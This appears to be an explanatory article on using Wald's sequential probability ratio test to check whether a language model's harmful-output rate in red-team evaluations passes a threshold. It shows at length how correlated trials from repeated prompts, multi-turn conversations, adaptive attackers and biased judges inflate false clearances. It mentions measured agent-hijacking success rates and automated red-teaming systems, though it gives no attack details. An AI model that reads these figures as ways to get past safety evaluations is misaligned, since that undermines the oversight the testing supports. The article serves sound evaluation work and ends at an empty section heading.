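# Sequential tests of a model's harmful-output rate when the trials are correlated

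## The harm rate, the threshold and the ways trials become dependent

A sequential test is a statistical test that evaluates results as they come in and stops as soon as they are conclusive. Abraham Wald developed the best-known one during the Second World War for industrial quality control. Red teams, which attack a language model to see whether it will produce harmful output, can save money with such a test because a clearly bad or clearly good model should not need thousands of trials. Wald's test has stated error rates, but its usual form assumes that trials are independent, which trials in a red-team run seldom are.

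A *trial* is one scored attempt to obtain a harmful output. It scores 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if it is not. The *harm rate* is the probability that a trial scores 1. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that this rate depends on the model, the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol, so it can change even when the model does not.

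The measured rate can change a lot with the attack used. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports that the strongest existing attack hijacked agents running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. The strongest new attack, which red-teamers wrote for that model, succeeded 81% of the time. The text around a prompt also matters. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, safety instructions in the system prompt (the standing text that precedes a user's message) improved how the model handled harmful requests.

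The choice of judge can change the measured harm rate even when the outputs are the same. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave identical outputs to eight automated judges. On the same 520 responses from Llama 3, one judge classified 1.9% as harmful and another 7.7%, while a human annotator classified 5.0% as harmful. The rate also depends on the cutoff. One of the judges scored responses from 1 to 5, and its harm rate was 4.6% when a score of 3 or higher counted as harmful but 1.3% when only a 5 did. A harm rate is therefore meaningful only for a stated model, source of prompts, sampling setting and judge, and a test of the rate applies to that whole combination.

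### The threshold and the two errors

Some evaluations compare a harm rate with a fixed threshold. The MLCommons consortium's AILuminate safety benchmark, for example, reserves its top grade for systems with fewer than 0.1% violating responses. A test cannot distinguish a rate just below the threshold from one just above it without an enormous number of trials, so the evaluator chooses an acceptable rate p0 below the threshold and an unacceptable rate p1 above it. The test has to distinguish p0 from p1, and either verdict is allowed when the true rate lies between them.

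In the running example, the acceptable rate is 1% and the unacceptable rate is 3%. The threshold r is midway between them at 2%, so each rate is δ = 1 percentage point away from it. These values are plausible, since Kaur uses 1% as the operating point for a frontier model, and the two readings of the 1-to-5 scores above, 4.6% and 1.3%, fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

The test can make two errors. A *false alarm* is a verdict that the harm rate is too high when it is really p0 or lower. A *false clearance* is a verdict that the harm rate is acceptable when it is really p1 or higher. The evaluator limits the probability of a false alarm to α and that of a false clearance to β. In the running example, both limits are 5%.

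Testing a harm rate is a standard problem when the number of trials is fixed beforehand. Suppose a tester runs 530 independent trials and declares the rate too high if ten or more are harmful. This *fixed-sample* test wrongly flags a model with a true harm rate of 1% in fewer than 5% of tests, and wrongly clears a model with a rate of 3% in fewer than 5%. These error rates assume that the tester checks the results once, after trial 530.

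Few people running an evaluation will wait that long to look at the results. Suppose the true harm rate is 1% and the evaluator looks after 5, 35 and 82 trials, each time using the cutoff that a fixed-sample test at the 5% level would set for that number of trials. The cutoffs are one harmful output after 5 trials, two after 35 and three after 82. Each look alone raises a false alarm in just under 5% of runs. But the false alarms at different looks occur in partly different runs, so the chance of at least one false alarm across the three looks is about 11%. The trials in this example are independent, so the increase comes entirely from looking more than once.

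In 1974, Klim McPherson showed clinicians that testing accumulating data ten times without adjustment raises a nominal 5% false-positive rate to nearly 20%, and that a stricter cutoff of 1.07% at every look brings it back to 5% (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025, *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*). More looks raise the error rate further. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated a leaderboard of six equally accurate models and examined it 200 times. Ranking intervals with a nominal error rate of 5% were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of runs. According to *Always Valid Inference* (2015), an experimenter who stops the first time the p-value drops below a fixed limit can reach a false-positive rate of 100% with unlimited data.

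McPherson's correction requires the evaluator to plan the number of looks in advance. A red team that wants to look at the results after every trial, without knowing how many trials there will be, needs a test designed for continuous looking. Wald's test allows this, but it assumes that the trials are independent.

### Five ways a run loses independence

Two trials are *independent* if the outcome of one does not change the probability that the other is harmful. If both have harm rate p, the probability that both are harmful is then p × p. In a run of independent trials, the next trial is harmful with probability p regardless of the earlier outcomes.

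Trials can easily become dependent without the evaluator noticing. Suppose one prompt in fifty elicits a harmful output half the time and the other forty-nine never do, so the harm rate is 1%. If the evaluator draws a fresh prompt for each trial, the trials are independent. If the evaluator draws one prompt and samples two outputs from it, both are harmful with probability 1/50 × 1/4, or 0.5%, compared with 0.01% under independence. The trials are dependent even though the model generates each output separately, with fresh randomness, because a harmful first output means that the prompt is one of the bad ones, and the second output is then harmful with probability 50%. A *cluster* is a group of trials that share something in this way, such as a prompt, a template, a seed or a conversation.

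Sampling several outputs per prompt is the most common way to create clusters, and real prompts differ much as the imaginary ones do. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave small open-weight models 876 harmful prompts, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds. Llama 3.1 8B's responses received the same verdict all 20 times on 68% of the prompts. Most prompts were consistently refused, but requests for copyrighted text got full compliance 45.9% of the time. CAISI found a similar pattern when it repeated attacks. Across five kinds of hijacking task, the average success rate was 57% on the first attempt and 80% when the attacker could try 25 times. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly succeed. The shortfall makes sense if some attacks nearly always work and others hardly ever do.

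Prompts can form a cluster without being identical. Kaur notes that benchmark writers generate many prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families, and that responses within a family are correlated. Published results can make the clusters hard to see. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which Kaur examines, covers 328 prompts with five sampled responses each and reports that four prompts had a response more harmful than a reference refusal. The card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, although it mentions that one of the four prompts got past the model in about half of its samples.

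Reusing a seed also makes trials dependent. A seed is the number that starts the random-number generator from which the model samples its words. The same prompt, seed and settings should give the same output, so repeating them adds no new evidence. At temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next word, even a new seed changes little. Larsen found that between 5% and 12% of prompts, depending on the model, changed verdict across five seeds at temperature zero, partly because of noise from the computing hardware and the judge. For the other 88% to 95% of prompts, all five trials gave the same verdict. At temperature 1, the share that changed verdict rose to between 12% and 24%. Larsen also used the same five seeds for every prompt, which in principle links trials across prompts, though probably only weakly, since the same random numbers act on quite different text.

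When an evaluator scores every turn of a conversation as a trial, the trials are dependent because the model's input at each turn includes the earlier turns and its own answers. Its chance of producing harmful output may therefore depend on whether it has just refused or has just written half of a harmful document. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, warn that a model which handles an isolated prompt safely may fail once state has accumulated. The same model can also compare differently with other models in single-turn and multi-turn tests. Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but in multi-turn tests it did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5.

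Trials become dependent when the attacker learns from earlier ones. CART is an automated red-teaming system in which one model writes the attacks, a second is the target and a third judges the result. After a first round of broad coverage, the system allocates more of its budget to the categories of harm with high running averages of risk scores, and the attacking model receives excerpts from recent attempts when it writes the next one. A success at trial 40 therefore changes the attack at trial 41. Zhang and colleagues say that the resulting counts do not estimate how common failures are in deployment. Kaur goes further and counts a hundred probes from one expert, each shaped by the last, as a single trial. That may be too severe, since tests on the conditional harm rate can get some information from the individual probes, but the probes are not a hundred independent trials.

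The last source of dependence is the judge, because its mistakes vary with the topic. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama 3 responses that the human annotator had marked as harmful, and 14 of those 16 answered requests for misinformation. OpenAI's moderation tool wrongly flagged 34 responses from the same model; 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. Trials on one topic will therefore tend to be misjudged together. A fixed judge with a fixed bias doesn't create dependence; it only shifts the harm rate, and by the definition above the shift is part of the rate.

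Asking the same judge again adds little information. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open-weight models judge ten times whether each answer agreed with a reference answer. On the balanced half of their benchmark, where right and wrong answers were equally common, ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A second judge from another developer should help more, but the benefit may still be limited. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that different models share a substantial part of their mistakes, and that more accurate models share more.

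### Exchangeable and serial correlation

Correlation measures how far two trials depart from independence. It is 0 for independent trials, 1 for trials that always agree, and positive whenever two trials are both harmful with probability greater than p × p, where p is the harm rate. Both the size of the correlation and its pattern over the run matter for a sequential test, and there are two patterns to distinguish.

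Correlation is *exchangeable* when all trials in a cluster are equally related, however far apart the evaluator ran them. Here are four prompts with eight outputs each:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Prompt C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

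The only pattern in prompt B's row is that the prompt tends to elicit harmful outputs. The order of the eight outputs carries no information, so output 1 is as informative about output 8 as about output 2.

Correlation is *serial* when the relation fades with distance. Here are four conversations of eight turns, again with six harmful outputs in 32 trials:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
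| Conversation A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Conversation B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conversation C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Conversation D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The harmful turns come in streaks. After one harmful turn, the next is more likely to be harmful too, but after a few turns the streak no longer affects the probability of harm. Shuffling the turns would remove this pattern.

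Suppose neighbouring trials have a correlation of 0.5. If the correlation is exchangeable, it is still 0.5 between trials a hundred places apart in the same cluster. If it is serial and halves with every step, it is 0.25 at a distance of two, 0.125 at three and about 0.001 at ten. An evaluator facing serial correlation can therefore get nearly independent trials by leaving gaps, for example by scoring only every tenth turn. Gaps don't reduce exchangeable correlation, and neither does running the prompts in random order. Two outputs from the same prompt are just as strongly correlated with 300 other trials between them, although they are harder to recognise as a pair.

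Shared prompts, templates and seeds produce the exchangeable pattern, and so does a judge whose errors depend on the topic. Zhang and Martinez model their repeated ratings this way, giving each item its own probability of acceptance and treating the ratings as independent given that probability. Turns of a conversation are a natural example of serial correlation, although a conversation that opens with an unusually effective prompt may show both patterns, with a higher harm rate throughout and streaks within it. A learning attacker such as CART fits neither pattern. A success at trial 40 can still affect which attacks it chooses at trial 400, so the harm rate itself changes during the run.

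## Wald's sequential test and the indifference region

Wald developed his test for inspecting military equipment, where each item is either defective or sound. According to the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis*, some inspectors already used two stages, taking a second sample only if the first was inconclusive, and Bartky extended the idea to many stages in 1943. Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) set out the general theory of a test that can stop after any item. A US government catalogue lists the paper as a wartime research report that is "No longer restricted".

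### The score and its two boundaries

The *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT) compares how well two harm rates, p0 and p1, explain the same results. In the running example, a harmful output is three times as probable at a rate of 3% as at 1%, and a harmless output is 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98, times as probable. If the trials are independent, multiplying these factors over the whole run gives the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the observed results at p1 divided by their probability at p0.

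It is easier to add logarithms than to multiply ratios. The test therefore keeps a score that starts at 0 and changes after each trial:

- a harmful trial adds ln(p1/p0)
- a harmless trial adds ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)), which is negative

The test stops and raises an alarm when the score is at least ln((1 − β)/α). It stops and clears the model when the score is at most ln(β/(1 − α)). Otherwise the evaluator runs another trial.

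These boundaries follow from the two error limits. Suppose the test raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio reaches B. Every run that ends in an alarm is then at least B times as probable at p1 as at p0, so the total probability of an alarm is at least B times as large at p1. The evaluator wants that probability to be 1 − β at p1 and α at p0, which suggests setting B to (1 − β)/α. The same argument for clearances gives the lower boundary.

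In the running example, a harmful trial adds about 1.099 to the score and a harmless one subtracts about 0.0204. The boundaries are at plus and minus ln 19, or 2.944. A run without any harmful output reaches −2.939 after 144 trials and −2.959 after 145, so the test clears the model at trial 145. Two harmful outputs cannot raise an alarm, because they add only 2.197. Three can if at most 17 harmless trials come before the third. With 17 the score reaches 2.949, but with 18 it reaches only 2.928.

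One harmful output cancels about 54 harmless ones. An evaluator can work out all the stopping points before the run and then only has to count:

| Harmful outputs so far | Alarm if the count is reached by trial | Clearance if the count is still the same at trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 145 |
| 1 | – | 200 |
| 2 | – | 254 |
| 3 | 20 | 309 |
| 4 | 75 | 364 |
| 5 | 129 | 419 |
| 6 | 184 | 474 |

The boundaries are slightly approximate because the score rarely lands exactly on them. The score moves down in tiny steps, so it barely passes the lower boundary, but a harmful output can carry it well past the upper one. Following all possible runs of the example through the table gives a false-alarm probability of about 3.5% and a false-clearance probability just over 5%. With Wald's boundaries, neither can exceed 5.3%. An evaluator who needs a strict 5% limit can move the boundaries out to ln(1/α)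 and ln β, which are plus and minus 2.996, but the test will then take a few more trials.

### Why the test needs two rates

If the evaluator set p0 and p1 to the same value, both steps would be zero and the score would never change. No other test would work with a single threshold either, because the probability of an alarm changes smoothly with the true harm rate and can't jump from 5% just below a threshold of 2% to 95% just above it. The *indifference region* between p0 and p1 is the range of harm rates over which that probability can rise.

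The *operating characteristic* of a test is the probability of each verdict at each true harm rate. Wald described a general method for deriving it in a memorandum of April 1944 to Columbia University's Statistical Research Group. For a true rate p, one first finds the number h, other than zero, that satisfies

p × (p1/p0)^h + (1 − p) × ((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))^h = 1.

If the test stops when the likelihood ratio rises to B or falls to A, the probability of clearance is approximately (B^h − 1)/(B^h − A^h). In the example, B is 19 and A is 1/19, so the formula simplifies to 1/(1 + 19^(−h)). At a rate of 1%, h is 1 and the test clears the model 95% of the time. At 3%, h is −1 and the test clears it 5% of the time. Between these rates, h passes through zero, where the formula's limiting value is one half. The table gives these probabilities and the average number of trials, which the next part derives.

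| True harm rate | Probability of clearance | Probability of alarm | Expected trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.7% | 0.3% | 198 |
| 1% | 95% | 5% | 287 |
| 1.5% | 73% | 27% | 380 |
| 2% | 38% | 62% | 368 |
| 2.5% | 14% | 86% | 278 |
| 3% | 5% | 95% | 201 |
| 4% | 0.7% | 99.3% | 119 |

The probability of clearance falls as the harm rate rises, so a test built from just two rates also limits errors at every rate outside the indifference region. The test is less likely to wrongly flag a model at 0.5% than one at 1%, and less likely to wrongly clear a model at 4% than one at 3%.

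Inside the indifference region, the test can give either verdict. The two verdicts are equally likely at a harm rate of about 1.82%, so two evaluations of the same model at that rate would disagree half the time. This rate differs from the 2% threshold because the test uses the ratios of probabilities at 1% and 3%, not their midpoint. An evaluator who wants an even chance at exactly 2% would have to change p0 or p1.

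The indifference region also limits what an evaluator can conclude from a verdict. A clearance is strong evidence that the harm rate is below 3%, since the test clears a model at 3% or more only about 5% of the time. It is much weaker evidence that the rate is below 1%, because the test usually clears a model at 1.5% too. Likewise, an alarm is strong evidence only that the rate is above 1%. An evaluator who reports that a model "meets the 2% threshold" should therefore also state p0 and p1.

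### How many trials the test needs

The *expected sample size* is the average number of trials before the test stops. If the trials are independent, the average final score equals the average number of trials multiplied by the average step. At a harm rate of 1%, the average step is 0.01 × 1.099 − 0.99 × 0.0204, or about −0.0092. The final score is about −2.944 in 95% of runs and +2.944 in 5%, which averages −2.65. Dividing −2.65 by the unrounded step gives about 287 trials. At a harm rate of 3%, the average step is larger in magnitude, about +0.0132, so the expected sample size is smaller, about 201 trials.

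A fixed-sample test with the same rates and error limits needs about 494 trials by the normal approximation. The sequential test saves 42% of these on average if the harm rate is 1%, and 59% if it is 3%. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026) prove in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* that, in an idealised version of the test where the score moves continuously, the saving for equal error limits always lies between 36% and 75%. At limits of 5% it is 51%, about midway between the example's two figures. The saving grows very slowly as the error limits shrink, reaching 70% only at limits of about 0.00002%.

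The figures of 287 and 201 assume that the score stops exactly on a boundary. Allowing for the score's jumps past the upper boundary raises them to about 297 and 230. The fixed-sample figure also rises when calculated exactly, as the 530-trial test in the previous section shows, so the savings hardly change.

The cost depends most on the width of the indifference region. Here the threshold stays at 2% and both error limits stay at 5%:

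| Acceptable and unacceptable rates | Expected trials at p0 | Expected trials at p1 | Fixed-sample test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 3% | 287 | 201 | 494 |
| 1.5% and 2.5% | 1,109 | 939 | 2,087 |
| 1.75% and 2.25% | 4,311 | 3,971 | 8,450 |
| 1.9% and 2.1% | 26,380 | 25,532 | 52,995 |

Halving the distance δ multiplies the required sample size by about four in both the sequential and the fixed-sample test. Doerks and colleagues show the same rule in their idealised version, where both sample sizes grow with the inverse square of the signal-to-noise ratio. Sequential testing roughly halves the sample size, but distinguishing rates that are close together still takes many samples.

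Tightening the error limits adds fewer trials than narrowing the indifference region. In the running example, reducing both limits from 5% to 1% raises the expected sample size from 287 to 488 for a model at 1%, and from 201 to 342 for a model at 3%. An evaluator who fears false clearances more than false alarms can tighten only β. Lowering β to 0.1% while keeping α at 5% raises the expected sample size for a model at 1% to about 690, because the score has to fall much further before the test can clear the model. A model at 3% needs only about 227 trials, since the alarm boundary hardly moves.

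### Optimality and its limits

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with false-alarm and false-clearance probabilities as low as a given SPRT's needs fewer trials on average at either of the two chosen rates, p0 and p1. It is surprising that one test minimizes both averages, because one might expect a test to trade speed at one rate for speed at the other.

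*Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates an older bound of Wald's that explains most of this. The bound is a minimum average number of trials, equal to the evidence needed for a verdict divided by the average evidence from one trial. In the running example, no sequential test with error probabilities of at most 5% can average fewer than 287 trials when the harmful-output rate is 1%, or fewer than 201 when it is 3%. These are exactly the figures from the formula above. An SPRT that always stopped exactly on a boundary would attain them, so it would be optimal. For scores that jump past a boundary, Wald and Wolfowitz used a longer argument to show that the test minimises a weighted sum of the two error probabilities and the two expected sample sizes.

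The theorem applies only at p0 and p1, but a real model's rate may well lie between them. There the score drifts little in either direction, and the test takes longest. In the running example, the formula gives a peak expected sample size of nearly 390, still below the 494 of the fixed-sample test. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* warns that the sequential test can need more trials on average than the fixed-sample test. If the evaluator lowered both error limits to 0.5%, a model in the middle of the region would need about 1,250 trials on average, compared with 1,210 for a fixed sample.

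Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss asked which test has the smallest expected sample size at the rate that requires the most samples. Gary Lorden found a good approximate answer, the *2-SPRT*, which runs two one-sided tests using a third rate inside the indifference region. One test measures evidence against p0 and can only raise an alarm, while the other measures evidence against p1 and can only clear the model. The result comes from whichever test stops first. The 2-SPRT may suit a red team that expects most of its models to be borderline, although it is somewhat slower than Wald's test on clearly good or clearly bad ones.

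Some runs are also much longer than the average. The SPRT always stops eventually, but it has no maximum length, and at a harm rate near 1.8% more than one run in twenty lasts over 1,000 trials. Most evaluators will want to *truncate* the test by setting a limit on its length in advance. With a limit of 530 trials in the running example, about 8% of runs at a harm rate of 1% and about 7% of runs at 3% will reach the limit without a verdict.

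The evaluator could settle these runs by the sign of the score, raising an alarm if it is positive. At trial 530 this means an alarm for ten or more harmful outputs, the same cutoff as in the fixed-sample test. But this adds errors and raises the false-clearance probability to about 6.5%. A higher limit would reduce these extra errors, and reporting the unfinished runs as inconclusive would avoid them.

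### From factory lots to software and language models

In *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, published half a century after Wald's paper, Håkan Younes and Reid Simmons use his test to check whether a software system has a property with at least a given probability, for example whether it reaches a certain state within ten seconds at least 99% of the time. An exact calculation may be impossible for complex systems, so they simulate the system repeatedly, score each run 1 or 0 and apply the SPRT. They place an indifference region of width 2δ around the threshold so that the user can choose both error limits freely.

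The approach became known as *statistical model checking*. PRISM, a widely used program for verifying probabilistic systems, uses the SPRT by default when a user runs a simulated check of a probability threshold from the command line. PRISM's *Statistical Model Checking* explains that the user sets the half-width δ and a single limit for both kinds of error. The simulator starts every run from the same state and can draw fresh random numbers each time, which makes the trials independent, as Wald's test assumes. A red team can't assume that its trials are independent.

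Younes and Simmons also allow for scoring errors. If a scorer misses at most a fraction a of true cases and wrongly flags at most a fraction b of the others, the measured rate lies between p(1 − a) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − b), where p is the true rate. They compute the likelihood ratio for the least favourable values in that range and stop only if even those values justify a verdict.

The judge's errors narrow the indifference region when a red team wants to test the true rate of harm rather than the rate its judge measures. Suppose the judge misses up to 20% of harmful outputs and flags up to 1% of harmless ones. A true rate of 1% could then be measured as 1.99%, and a true rate of 3% as 2.4%. The region shrinks from two percentage points to 0.41, and the expected number of trials at its lower end rises from 287 to about 7,000. If the judge flagged up to 2% of harmless outputs, the measured rate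 could be higher for the acceptable model than for the unacceptable one, and no number of trials would reliably tell them apart. When harm is rare, false flags are therefore a bigger problem than misses.

In 2026, several researchers proposed the same test for language-model agents, where trials are expensive. Bhardwaj (2026) estimates in *AgentAssay* that one complex agent run on a frontier model costs $5 to $15. The AgentAssay system checks whether an agent has become worse after a change to its prompt, tools or model. It tests whether the pass rate meets a threshold or has fallen below it by a stated margin, and it reportedly needs 78% fewer trials.

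A saving that large probably doesn't come from the SPRT alone, because it is above the 75% ceiling that Doerks and colleagues found for models at one of the two chosen rates. A saving can exceed that ceiling if the agent's rate is far outside the indifference region, or if the fixed sample used for comparison is larger than necessary. AgentAssay's formula for the fixed sample includes a factor of two that is needed when comparing two measured rates but not when testing one rate against a fixed threshold.

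The choice of baseline matters even more in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026). A behavioral contract is a formal set of rules for an agent, and the test is used to decide whether the agent's success rate is at most 85% or at least 95%. With an error limit of 5%, the SPRT needs roughly 58 sessions and a fixed sample needs 184, an apparent reduction of more than two thirds.

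But Hoeffding's inequality gives 184 sessions for estimating any success rate to within ten percentage points, which is harder than telling 85% from 95%. A fixed-sample test designed for those two rates needs about 90 sessions by the normal approximation, so the reduction is closer to 36%. Wald's full formula for the sequential test gives 52 sessions at a success rate of 95%, which raises the reduction to about 42%. The sequential test is still worth using, but its advantage is about what the theory predicts. Bhardwaj and colleagues also caution that the error limit holds only for a stopping rule fixed in advance, and they use a different test for teams that want to stop whenever they like.

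The tester also has to fix the two rates in advance. *Many Steps into One* (2026) considers the SPRT for deciding when an agent may replace live reasoning with a stored procedure. The natural rates for that test depend on the accuracy of live reasoning, which the tester has to estimate from a limited number of runs. According to the paper, the probability of wrongly approving a stored procedure can then exceed its stated limit.

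A red team would have the same problem if it took its acceptable rate from the measured harm rate of an earlier model. Suppose the earlier model's true rate was 1.5% but a lucky sample showed 1%. If a new model's true rate were also 1.5%, the test would raise a false alarm about 27% of the time, although the red team believes the false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

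## Where Wald's error bound uses independence

Wald's limits on false alarms and false clearances also hold for dependent trials, as long as the score is the logarithm of the true likelihood ratio for the whole run. The score in the previous section meets this condition only if the trials are independent, because it treats the likelihood ratio as a product of one fixed factor per trial. If an evaluator uses that score when trials are correlated, the limits no longer apply. In one simple case, the actual rate of false clearances is 63%, although the test was set to limit it to 5%.

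### The proof, premise by premise

The previous section derived the likelihood ratio B at which the test raises an alarm. That argument rests on four premises:

1. Each hypothesis, a harm rate of p0 or of p1, gives a probability to every possible run of results. Call these probabilities P0 and P1.
2. The likelihood ratio of a run is its P1 divided by its P0.
3. The decision to stop after a trial depends only on the results up to that trial.
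4. A run that ends in an alarm ends there once and for all, so no run counts twice.

By the second premise, every run that ends in an alarm is at least B times as probable under P1 as under P0. The third and fourth premises make it possible to add up the probabilities of all such runs, whatever their lengths, which gives

P1(alarm) ≥ B × P0(alarm).

P1(alarm) is at most 1, so P0(alarm) is at most 1/B. Swapping the hypotheses in the same argument gives a bound on false clearances. With Wald's boundaries, the two inequalities together imply that the actual error probabilities sum to at most α + β, which is 10% in the running example.

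Independence is not among the premises. The lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) prove the bound for independent observations, but no step of the proof uses independence. Phatarfod uses Wald's boundaries for correlated data in *Sequential Tests for Normal Markov Sequence*, on the ground that the argument "remains valid even if the observations are not independent". The Encyclopedia of Mathematics also says the error inequalities still hold for such data, though the likelihood ratio may be harder to compute.

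The harm rate alone determines the probability of every run only if the trials are independent, so the first premise is harder to satisfy when they are dependent. For example, a harm rate of 1% could mean that every prompt elicits harm once in a hundred attempts, or that one prompt in a hundred always does. A run with three harmful outputs in a row has very different probabilities in these two cases, so the evaluator has to specify the dependence as well as the rate to compute a likelihood ratio.

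The bound holds even if the test never stops. Suppose a red team samples one prompt repeatedly and always gets the same result. If 1% of prompts are harmful under one hypothesis and 3% under the other, the true likelihood ratio is either 3 or 0.98 after the first output and stays there. A test with the correct score would run forever without reaching a verdict, so it would make no errors and the bound would still hold. The proof that Wald's test always stops does use independence, because it divides the run into blocks and multiplies their probabilities.

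### Where independence comes in

The probability of a whole run is always a product of conditional probabilities:

P(x1, …, xn) = P(x1) × P(x2 | x1) × … × P(xn | x1, …, xn−1).

Each factor is the probability of one result given all the earlier ones. If the trials are independent, the earlier results make no difference, and every factor is p for a harmful output and 1 − p for a harmless one. Only then does each harmful output multiply the likelihood ratio by p1/p0. (For the false-alarm limit alone, a weaker condition is enough: the conditional probability of harm must never exceed p0.)

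If a prompt always gives the same result, two harmful outputs from it have probability 3% at the unacceptable rate and 1% at the acceptable rate, so the true likelihood ratio is 3. The product formula treats the outputs as independent and gives 9. The test may therefore raise an alarm at a computed ratio of 19 when the true ratio is only 3, and the second premise fails.

The formula for the expected sample size also requires independence. In *Private Sequential Hypothesis Testing for Statisticians*, Zhang, Mei and Cummings (2022) write the likelihood ratio for data with any dependence and state Wald's approximations for the two error rates before they assume independence, which they do only to derive the expected number of observations.

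Under that formula, the average final score equals the average number of trials times the average step. To prove it, we add up the steps trial by trial, counting step j only in runs that reach trial j. Whether a run reaches trial j depends on the first j − 1 results. If the trials are independent, those results don't affect step j, so its average contribution is the probability of reaching trial j times the average step. Adding the probabilities of reaching each trial gives the expected number of trials. If the trials are correlated, the runs that reach trial j may have an unusually high or low chance of harm there, so the proof no longer works.

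The formula for the probability of clearance at other harm rates also relies on independent trials, since its exponent h comes from an equation for a single trial. The theorem that no test with equally low error rates needs fewer trials on average has the same limitation. Fuh (2003), in *SPRT and CUSUM in Hidden Markov Models*, points out that Wald and Wolfowitz's argument for the theorem fails without independent, identically distributed observations.

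### Ten identical outputs per prompt

Suppose an evaluator draws prompts at random and samples each one ten times in a row, and the ten outputs always receive the same verdict. The harm rate is then the share of prompts that produce harmful outputs. The evaluator runs the test from the previous section unchanged, as if every output were an independent trial.

A harmless prompt lowers the score by 0.204, ten times the usual step. After 14 harmless prompts the score is −2.857, just above the lower boundary of −2.944. The fifth output of the fifteenth prompt takes it below the boundary, and the test clears the model at trial 145 as usual, but with outputs from only 15 prompts.

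The test always stops before it has counted all ten outputs from a harmful prompt, which would together raise the score by 10.99. If the first prompt is harmful, the test raises an alarm at the third output. Even after 14 harmless prompts, six harmful outputs are enough to raise an alarm. The test therefore raises an alarm at the first harmful prompt, or clears the model if the first 15 prompts are harmless.

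Both error probabilities were supposed to be 5%. At a harm rate of 1%, the error probability is the chance of at least one harmful prompt among 15, which is 1 − 0.99^15, or about 14%. At 3%, it is the chance of none, which is 0.97^15, or about 63%.

The test also stops early, which an evaluator might well mistake for efficiency. It uses about 135 trials on average at a harmful-output rate of 1% and 117 at 3%, while the formula predicts 287 and 201. The formula assumes that each trial has the average chance of harm, but here a run reaches its tenth trial only if the first prompt is harmless, so the tenth output is never harmful.

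Correlation raises the false-clearance rate more than the false-alarm rate because harm is rare. Each harmless result is weak evidence of a low harm rate, so the test needs 145 of them to clear a model. If it counts ten outputs per prompt as ten results when together they carry the information of one, it stops after 15 prompts. A model with a 3% harm rate averages only 0.45 harmful prompts in 15, so most runs contain none and falsely clear the model. Stopping early also leaves less opportunity for a false alarm, since a model with a 1% harm rate averages only 0.15 harmful prompts in 15.

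The likelihood ratios show the same asymmetry. Both verdicts have far too little support, but a clearance has less. After 15 harmless prompts, the true odds favour a rate of 1% over 3% by only 1.36 to 1, although the score indicates 19 to 1. One harmful prompt favours 3% over 1% by between 2.3 and 3 to 1, depending on how many harmless prompts came before it.

With more repetitions, one of the two errors increases and the other decreases. The next table shows the case where all outputs for a prompt agree and the test is unchanged.

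| Outputs per prompt | Harmless prompts that clear the model | False alarms at 1% | False clearances at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145 | 3.5% | just over 5% |
| 5 | 29 | 23.5% | 42.3% |
| 10 | 15 | 14.0% | 63.3% |
| 20 | 8 | 7.7% | 78.4% |
| 50 | 3 | 3.0% | 91.3% |

The second column is for runs with no harmful outputs. With 50 outputs per prompt, the false-alarm rate is back below its limit, but only because the test never uses more than three prompts. An evaluator who checked the test only on models known to be acceptable would find no problem, even though the test cleared nine in ten of the models with a 3% harmful-output rate.

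If one harmful prompt is enough for an alarm, waiting longer before clearing the model would not repair the test. The evaluator would have to see 99 harmless prompts to bring false clearances down to 5%. But a model at 1% has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful prompt among 99, so false alarms would be as frequent as false clearances were before.

The correct score avoids the problem. Once the first output of a prompt is known, the other nine have probability 1 under both hypotheses, so they multiply the score by 1. The score then changes only once per prompt, and the test becomes Wald's test with prompts as trials. Its error limits hold again, and it needs 145 prompts to clear a model that produces no harmful outputs. The nine repetitions cost money but add no information. Real prompts usually fall between this extreme and full independence, and an evaluator can measure how far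 a given set of prompts departs from independence.

### Streaks of harmful outputs

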